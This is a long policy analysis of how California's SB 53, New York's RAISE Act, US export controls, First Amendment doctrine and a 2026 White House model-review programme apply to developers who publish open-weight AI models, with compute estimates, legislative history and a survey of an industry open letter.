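Companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A hosting company that sells access to Kimi K3 therefore has no duties under the act, and neither does a bank that runs the model unchanged.

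Publishing weights counts as deploying a model because both laws define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

### What developers have to do

The duties below come from the enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), and from the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate.

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York |
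|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Alert an authority to an incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
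| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | All frontier developers | Yes | No |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large ones only | Yes | Yes |
| Add risk assessments and their results to the transparency report | Large ones only | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large ones only | Yes | Yes |
| Register with the state and help pay for the regulator | Large ones only | No | Yes |
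| Maximum civil penalty per violation | Large ones only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The basic transparency report is a short list of the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A model card with this information is enough. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models already had a card of some kind, so this duty should add little work for most publishers.

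Developers with revenue of $500 million or less face no civil penalty for breaking the transparency and reporting rules, but in California their employees can sue over retaliation.

In its framework, a large developer must explain how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds and how it decides whether to release a model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

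Neither state sets a standard that a model must meet before release. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) argues that legislators should set one. A large developer can decide how much risk is acceptable in an open release, but it must publish its framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to withhold the weights of any model with a certain dangerous ability, it could be fined for publishing such a model. The framework must also cover protection against theft, but only for "unreleased" weights, so this duty does not conflict with publication.

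### Incidents involving downloaded copies

If someone downloaded a frontier model, removed its refusals and used it to help make a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, that would probably be a critical safety incident. Both laws require developers to report any such incident "pertaining to" one of their frontier models. Neither limits this duty to copies under the developer's control, whereas SB 1047 did so for derivatives. A modified copy may be different enough that the duty no longer applies, but neither law specifies how different it must be.

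The publisher does not have to monitor other people's computers. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. A publisher that read about the attack in a newspaper might therefore have to file a report.

### What legislators removed

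After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls the new bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and RAISE apply only to model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed duties on cloud computing companies and auditors.

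New York's legislature passed a stricter version of RAISE in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. Hochul has since signed the amendments, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Earlier provision | Current law | Consequence for a publisher of weights |
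|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 and the first RAISE: no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban | Removable safeguards do not by themselves make publication unlawful |
| SB 1047: reasonable care to prevent harm from derivatives | No equivalent | No specific duty to prevent harm from other people's versions |
| SB 1047: ability to shut down copies the developer controls | No equivalent | No shutdown duty |
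| SB 1047: yearly independent audit | Large developers describe how they use outside assessors | No mandatory audit |
| SB 1047: fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, or 30 per cent for later violations | Up to $1 million in California | The maximum does not rise with the size of the model |
| First RAISE: duties depend on spending on compute | Heavier duties depend on revenue | A developer with high costs and little income has only the basic duties |
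| First RAISE: fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Lower penalties |

The most important change for open-weight developers is the removal of any test a model must pass before release. Under SB 53, a harmful incident is not in itself a violation. A developer can still face an ordinary negligence claim, because both laws leave other legal duties in place. RAISE also states that a large developer may argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

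The revenue test helps companies that spend heavily on training and give away the resulting models. The original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). A company that spent $150 million on such models and earned $80 million a year would have been subject to all of that law's duties. Under the amended law, it has only the basic duties and faces no civil penalty for breaching them. The new revenue threshold is identical to SB 53's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

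SB 53 also became weaker in the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft required yearly outside audits from 2030. That draft also let the Attorney General update the definition of covered models, but now only the legislature can change the thresholds.

SB 53 and RAISE are less favourable to publishers than SB 1047 in one respect, because they have a narrower exception for information available from other sources. They exclude information only if it is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so a publisher cannot argue that its model adds no risk because a smaller general-purpose model already gives the same instructions.

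### How later fine-tuning counts

Both laws add the compute from the original training run to the compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the finished model is a frontier model.

The rule is less clear when another company does the fine-tuning. Suppose a startup adds 2 × 10^24 operations to an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26. The new version is a frontier model because its total training compute is above the threshold. But the laws define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold. The startup has used only 2 per cent of that amount, so it has no duties if only its own compute counts.

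A stricter reading would also count the original developer's compute, because the definition of a frontier model includes the original training run. Anyone who fine-tuned a model above the threshold would then become a frontier developer, however little compute the fine-tuning used. California's legislature probably did not intend this, since it wrote in its findings that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But neither law has a clear limit like the EU's one-third rule.

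The stricter reading would matter most to large customers. A bank with more than $500 million in revenue that fine-tuned such a model for its own staff would have to publish a safety framework. For now this problem is mostly theoretical, because few open-weight models are likely to exceed the threshold. Composer 2, at about 1.15 × 10^25 operations in the earlier illustration, is far below it.

### Which open-weight developers are covered

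**Moonshot.** Kimi K3 is probably not a frontier model. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time. That share of its 2.8 trillion parameters is 50 billion, and the parts that process every token could bring the total to about 65 billion. Moonshot's token count is uncertain, but *Limite 1B* (2026) gives 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, which can serve as a rough guide:

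6 × (65 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) = 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only 14 per cent of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Kimi K3 would have to be trained on about 256 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which the laws count, but that stage would have to use about six times as much compute as the rest of the training to bring the total to 10^26.

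Moonshot also appears to be below the revenue threshold. Its annual recurring revenue, a projection from current subscriptions and sales, passed $100 million only in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot, and adding either company's revenue would put Moonshot over the threshold, but an investor counts as an affiliate only if it controls the company. So if Kimi K3 turned out to be a frontier model, Moonshot would probably have only the basic duties.

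Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so its status under the laws depends on training compute. The largest open-weight Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters for each token (its active parameters). It was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 5 per cent of the 10^26 threshold. The figure for the newer Qwen3.5 is less certain, because *Limite 1B* assumes the same number of tokens and warns that the true number may be higher. At 36 trillion tokens, a model would need about 463 billion active parameters to reach the threshold. Alibaba could still be a frontier developer because of a larger closed model.

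Estimates of the training compute for DeepSeek's 2026 models and of the company's revenue are too uncertain to determine whether the laws cover those models. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's latest models were below the compute threshold, but the company has since released its V4 series.

American companies with large revenues have more reason to watch the compute threshold. If Amazon used more than 10^26 operations to train Ergo, the full set of duties applies. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, would need more than 550 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold. A company that is a large frontier developer because of its closed models can still publish a smaller open-weight model without a transparency report.

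The laws can apply to foreign companies. RAISE covers frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which would probably include weights that New Yorkers can download. But a fine would be difficult to collect from a company with no American office or assets.

### Effects on releases so far

There is no well-documented case of a developer delaying, changing or withholding an open-weight model because of SB 53 or RAISE. Webster and Xu report in *Kimi's Tightrope* that Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 only through its own service and published the weights later in July 2026, as it had promised. They attribute the new licence condition for hosting companies to Moonshot's need for revenue.

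This is weak evidence that the laws have no effect on releases. RAISE is not yet in force, SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and a company may shelve a release without explaining why. But the laws themselves give little reason to expect much effect, because they do not forbid any release and probably do not cover most open-weight developers.

### Possible changes in California

Both the thresholds and the duties are under review. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, after considering the views of the open-source community and others. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces. A lower compute threshold could extend the law to models such as Kimi K3.

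Political pressure for stricter rules grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks, wider incident reporting and kill switches, according to Moses. A kill-switch rule would raise the same problem as early drafts of SB 1047 unless it exempted downloaded copies.

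### Federal override

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The department set up a task force the next month, and Moses writes that California's laws are among its targets. The department could argue that the laws force companies to speak or burden trade between states. The order does not suspend SB 53 or RAISE, so developers must comply unless a court blocks the laws or Congress overrides them.

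A federal statute could remove all the duties described above or replace them with national ones. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Preempting these two laws would change little for a publisher whose models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A federal statute that also limited negligence claims could affect that publisher much more, because those claims do not depend on compute or revenue.

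Federal rules could also change the reporting duty without overriding state law. Both states can let developers meet this duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. A developer that did so in New York would still have to send the state a copy of each report.

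## US export controls and the exemption for published weights

Federal export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology out of the United States, but they mostly do not apply to information that is already public. Under a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a developer could have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a company in India, but not to post the same weights online.

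### How export control treats information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls under the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter has to work through several questions in order:

1. Do the regulations apply to the item at all? Published technology and software usually fall outside them.
2. Is the item on the control list, where each entry has a classification number?
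3. Does that entry require a licence for this destination and recipient?
4. If so, does an exception make the licence unnecessary?
5. If not, will BIS grant a licence? It presumes approval for some destinations and refusal for others.

Emailing a file to someone abroad is an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American businesses.

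Open weights are usually exempt from US export controls because they are published. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology or software is published once the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough.

The American test concerns only dissemination, while the European Commission considers whether a licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute a model. A licence that bans commercial use but lets anyone pass the files on would fail the European test and could meet the American one. Meta's Llama 4 licence, which excludes Europeans, is harder to classify. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that a model's status would depend on its licence terms.

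The definition has two exceptions. Some encryption software stays subject to export controls after publication, as do files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Both perform a task as well as convey information. As of August 2026, the definition had no exception for model weights, so BIS would probably have to add one before it could require a licence to publish them.

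### The January 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the first American export controls on model weights. It took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list. This entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, almost the same threshold that SB 1047 had used.

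BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to recreate. A model's architecture is often public or open to reverse engineering, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single theft could give a hostile group permanent access to everything the model can do.

The table shows how the rule would have applied to an American company with a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, if no open-weight model were as capable.

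| What the company does with the model | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Stores the weights in its own data centre in India | No, if it meets security conditions |
| Sends the weights to a German company in Germany | No, if the recipient meets security conditions |
| Sends the weights to an Indian company | Yes, and BIS presumes refusal |
| Sells Indian customers access through its own service | No |
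| Publishes the weights | No |

The rule treated 18 partners as low-risk, including Germany but not India. It also covered closed models made abroad if their developers had trained them on chips subject to American controls. A French company could therefore have needed an American licence to send its own model's weights to a company in Brazil.

BIS said it exempted open weights because it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, for example, and small companies had used open-weight models to build leading translation software. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks, in line with a July 2024 report on open weights by the NTIA,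 the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy.

### Closed models built on or compared with open ones

The exemption also covered some closed models. A company could fine-tune a published model and keep the new weights secret without making them subject to the controls, as long as the added training stayed within a limit. BIS's explanation of the rule put that limit at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. WilmerHale gives 10^25 operations or 10 per cent. If the original training took 10^26 operations and a company added 1.5 × 10^25, the new weights would be exempt under BIS's figures but controlled under WilmerHale's.

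Another provision exempted a closed model if its training took fewer operations than would be needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced open-weight one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal weights worse than those available free. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *The Parting Blow* that this threshold would rise as open-weight models improved.

How far the threshold would rise depended on how BIS measured the compute needed to reach an open-weight model's performance. Suppose a new open-weight model performs as well as a closed model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations. If BIS used that figure, all closed models trained with fewer operations would be exempt from control. But the publisher might have trained its model far more efficiently. The earlier estimate for Kimi K3 was only 1.4 × 10^25 operations, and if BIS used a figure like that, the threshold would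 stay at 10^26.

BIS said it wanted to free closed models from controls if they were less powerful than the best open one, which supports the first reading. On that reading, a Chinese company could have ended American controls on American models by publishing the weights of a more powerful one. If BIS had used general tests like Raschka's and counted the best open-weight model as published, the rule would have protected the leading closed models' weights for only a few months.

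### Withdrawal in 2025

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe. BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. It also promised a replacement but gave no date or details, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

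BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), they covered the use of chips to train AI models, the diversion of chips to other buyers, and the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. None of the documents replaced the controls on weights.

In June 2026 McGuire said that the administration was still not enforcing the Biden-era controls on models. That month, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the administration restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's closed models through a private letter that never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. No equivalent order has stopped an American developer from publishing weights.

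### Whether the exemption defeats the control

The exemption is hard to reconcile with BIS's own account of the danger. BIS wanted to refuse licences for most foreign recipients by default because one leak could spread a model's weights around the world. Publishing the weights spreads them worldwide immediately, yet the rule allowed it for a model of any size. A developer refused a licence to send weights to a customer could lawfully have published them for that customer to download.

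Few developers would have published their weights just to avoid the controls, because a company that publishes its best model gives competitors something it could have charged for. The rule was mainly a security requirement for companies that already planned to keep their weights secret. It would have done little to restrict developers with other reasons to publish, such as attracting users or weakening a rival.

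One argument for the exemption, made in the law and policy journal Just Security, is that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would destroy open access. American researchers and start-ups would lose models they use, while developers abroad could continue to publish. Export controls would also do little to prevent misuse by people inside the United States.

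Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that defenders need wide access to AI tools, and recommends dropping export controls that do not achieve their aims. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) stresses competition and customers' freedom to change suppliers. Microsoft has a commercial interest because it sells cloud computing that customers use to run open-weight models.

These objections are strongest against a control on all open-weight models. A control limited to a few models with proven dangerous abilities would burden ordinary users much less, though similar models from abroad would still be a problem. BIS's two factual reasons for the exemption have also weakened. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models, and some developers may soon publish the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if they have not already.

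### Where a ban on publication could take effect

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only if applied at the right "chokepoints". The possible chokepoints are the companies that a model passes through on its way to a user. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* describes this chain, in which one organisation releases the weights, a repository distributes them, another team may fine-tune them, and a company builds them into a product.

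A ban works best before a model is released, when only its developer has the files. Few American companies can train the largest models, and courts can reach their offices, staff and money. A ban also keeps lawful users from ever getting the model, and this loss is hard to measure because nobody knows what they would have done with it.

A ban at this point would not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek. BIS could claim authority over weights that foreign companies train on controlled chips, as it did for closed models in 2025, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company without American assets. A ban with a threshold of 10^26 operations would not apply to Kimi K3 if the estimate above is roughly right, and a much lower threshold would cover many more American developers.

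In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that people who want a banned model would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on an American cloud, and that both are subject to US law. Hugging Face could delete a repository and block new uploads of the same files. Modified versions would be harder to block because fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its files, so comparing uploads with a list of banned files would not find every version. The platform would have to test suspicious uploads or trust their publishers' descriptions, and it would remove some lawful models by mistake.

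Banning a model from a platform would not remove copies stored elsewhere. After Stability AI withdrew Stable Diffusion 2, users soon pointed one another to other copies. File size would do little to stop people from copying even the largest models. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A platform ban would therefore make a model harder to find, and would work better if it started before many people had downloaded the files.

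**Cloud providers.** Most people cannot run a very large model on their own machines, so cloud companies are a more promising place for control. Truth on the Market argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. The burden of enforcing a ban depends on what the cloud company sells. If it offers a named model as a service, it can stop offering it, and its customers have to switch to another model or another host. If it rents out bare machines, it does not normally know which files a customer loads, so it would have to inspect the machines, including those on which banks and hospitals process confidential data.

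A ban on cloud hosting would also become less effective as models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards caught up. Based on Epoch AI's figures for these cards, a ban might delay widespread access to a dangerous ability by about a year. That could still be useful if defenders used the time to fix vulnerabilities, but foreign clouds would shorten the delay. In September 2026, Lawfare described a plan to control hosting by making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

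A government could also forbid companies to use a banned model. Large companies would probably obey, because they answer to auditors, insurers and customers, but they are also among the users least likely to plan an attack. Even a careful company could break the rule by accident, because sellers do not always disclose the model behind a product, as with Cursor's Composer 2. Companies would need to trace the origin of every model in the products they buy, and the cost would fall hardest on small firms.

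MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy answers that governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse material without expecting perfect compliance, and that a ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web and make them unattractive to ordinary people and companies.

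Each of them is right about a different group of attackers. A ban might stop many of the opportunistic attackers in Commey's analysis, because they would have to find a hidden copy and the hardware to run it. It would do little against a foreign intelligence service. The comparison with guns is also limited because deleting one copy of a file, unlike seizing a gun, leaves other copies usable.

MacCarthy accepts that foreign hosts and publishers are the main gap, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. Without such an agreement, a ban could leave American users with fewer models while the banned ones stayed available abroad. Just Security argued in August 2026 that export controls still impose real costs on makers of advanced chips, but are unlikely to succeed where open-weight releases have spread innovation worldwide.

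### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Three challenges to these rules produced different results:

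- Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal court held in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed and struck down the licensing rules, because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants no adequate deadline or access to a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before a rehearing took place.
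- Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful.
- Philip Karn, an engineer, was free to export a book of encryption source code but not a disk with the same code. A federal court in Washington assumed in 1996 that the code was speech and upheld the restriction anyway, because the government was concerned with what the software could do. An appeals court later sent the case back after the rules changed.

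The Supreme Court never ruled on the question. The surviving appeals decision, in Junger's case, concerns source code, which people write and read. The Ninth Circuit panel had explicitly left open whether its reasoning covered object code, the version of a program that a machine runs.

Weights resemble object code in that an automated process produces them and nobody can understand a model by reading the numbers. But researchers study weights with special tools and publish them so that others can check and extend their work. A university that released a model for this purpose would have a stronger claim to be communicating than a company that distributed one as a product.

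Even if weights are speech, the government could win. In 2001 the Second Circuit treated computer code as speech but upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. Under this approach the government must show an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing a biological attack is clearly important enough. It would be harder to show that a ban helps, because a publisher could point to copies abroad or to an equally capable foreign model.

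A licensing system would also need fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and to bear the burden of proof there. It also required a prompt judicial decision. For weights, this would mean public criteria, such as whether a model shows certain abilities in specified tests, and a firm deadline for the government's review. The deadline could be hard to set, because thorough testing takes time and a developer loses customers while it waits.

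Current export law does not offer these protections. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from the general statute that lets people challenge federal agencies in court, though people can still bring constitutional claims. A private letter, such as the June 2026 letter, gives other publishers no criteria to follow. Congress would therefore probably need to create new procedures for a system that required permission to publish weights.

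A rule that stops a cloud company from running a model for paying customers looks more like regulation of a service than censorship. A rule against publishing or downloading the weights is more open to constitutional challenge, even if the model is foreign. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. If weights count as speech, Americans who want to download a Chinese model could rely on that decision, although the government would answer that a model, unlike a pamphlet, can be used to write malware.

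## The 2026 White House review of frontier models and its exemption for open weights

Since August 2026 the federal government has had a voluntary programme for testing the most capable closed AI models before release. The programme exempts open-weight models. The White House has not published the rules, and most public information about them comes from unnamed people who described a meeting on 4 August to reporters.

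### The June executive order

President Trump signed the order behind the programme on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had strictly limited the release of its model Mythos and warned that it was good at finding computer vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The threshold therefore depends on what a model can do, whereas the EU, California and New York rely mainly on training compute.

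Agencies also had to design a framework for early access. A developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order does not mention open weights. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing a model. However, another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used its export-control powers ten days later.

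### The shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

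Anthropic said only that the complete shutdown was "to ensure compliance". The newspaper Dawn attributes it to the complexity of screening users. That is plausible, because Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it would have had to establish their nationality.

The government did not explain the danger in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique that turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them too.

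Few capable open-weight models would meet this standard, and a similar order could not shut down copies people had already downloaded. Dawn reports that the episode made some customers more interested in open models.

The Commerce Department eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

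### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI also limited a closed model at the government's request. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says the company had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean notification rather than approval. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default.

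OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July, after further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July cited a source who said the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that companies need no such approval and that the government had granted none. The official was formally correct, but OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because it had just seen the government force two of its main competitor's models off the market.

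### Kimi K3 and the discussion of curbs

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July through its own service and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, which produces the parts of a website that users see.

Within days, parts of the administration were again discussing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Officials had blocked similar plans in 2025, as Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, objected that the leading closed-model laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

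According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, distinguished open models from alleged theft. He defended ordinary distillation as part of open innovation but condemned covert, industrial-scale distillation, which the administration accused Moonshot of carrying out.

On 23 July the American testing centre and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3. They found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. The results came out four days before the weights were due, so governments can test an open-weight model before its weights are published, at least if the developer first offers it as a service.

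### The industry letter of 24 July

The next day a large group of companies and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They made four main arguments for open weights:

- **Access.** Startups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models without training their own or paying the price of a leading closed model for every task.
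- **Competition.** Open weights create rivalry among cloud companies, chip makers and application developers as well as among model developers.
- **Customer control.** An organisation can keep control of its data, adapt the model to its needs and avoid dependence on one provider.
- **Security.** Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and outside researchers can find flaws in open models and help to fix them.

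The letter does not mention the June shutdown, but the shutdown supports the argument about control, because a company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working. The release of Kimi K3 also fits the claim about competition, since several hosting companies were selling the model from the start.

The security argument is less convincing, because publication gives attackers the same model as defenders and the signatories present no evidence about which side benefits more. They are right that closed models can be stolen and that relying on a few large providers creates single points of failure. But the developer of a closed model can correct a serious flaw for every user at once.

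The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control after release, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They favour testing and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" over a ban. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when a maker can withdraw its product, but a developer cannot recall open weights, so the harm may appear only after it is too late to prevent it.

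Their main requests to policymakers were:

- more computing power for startups and researchers;
- investment in shared datasets, tools and tests;
- no "premature restrictions" on open models;
- targeted legal action against unlawful copying, without broad limits on distillation.

They did not specify what evidence would justify a restriction. They also did not ask for an exemption from the White House review or mention China by name.

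### Who signed the letter

Microsoft's copy of the letter lists 273 organisations, which confirms reports of more than 270 signatories. An earlier figure of about 150 suggests that many joined later, but the list is alphabetical and undated, so it does not show which ones.

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta built the case against restrictions. The executives reportedly feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would secure their own market position by persuading the White House to act against Chinese rivals. All four companies are among the signatories, most of which have a commercial interest in open weights. Non-profits such as EleutherAI and Mozilla also signed.

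| Group | Examples | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Sales to everyone who runs a model, not only to a few large laboratories |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Microsoft, Amazon, Fireworks AI, Together AI | More models to run for paying customers |
| Publishers of open weights | Meta, Mistral | Freedom to publish and a larger body of developers using their models |
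| Companies that build products on models | Uber, DoorDash, Replit | Lower prices and a choice of suppliers |
| Developers of leading closed models | OpenAI, Google | Freedom to publish other models while keeping the best ones closed |

OpenAI's signature seems to conflict with its reported lobbying. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios in July that he had not been involved in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Even if the lobbying report is accurate, a company can support open weights in general and still want limits on Chinese competitors.

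Anthropic and Apple are not on the list, and neither are the main Chinese publishers, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain from curbs on cheaper alternatives. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory safety reviews of open and closed models, which would also burden Anthropic. Apple's absence is harder to interpret.

### The exemption announced on 4 August

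Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. The most detailed account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) from the same day, reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are released.

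Other reports differ on whose open models are exempt:

- Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal article, describes an exemption for open models made by American companies.
- Bloomberg, in the article carried by The Straits Times, says officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing.
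- Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, report an exemption for open models without dividing them by country.

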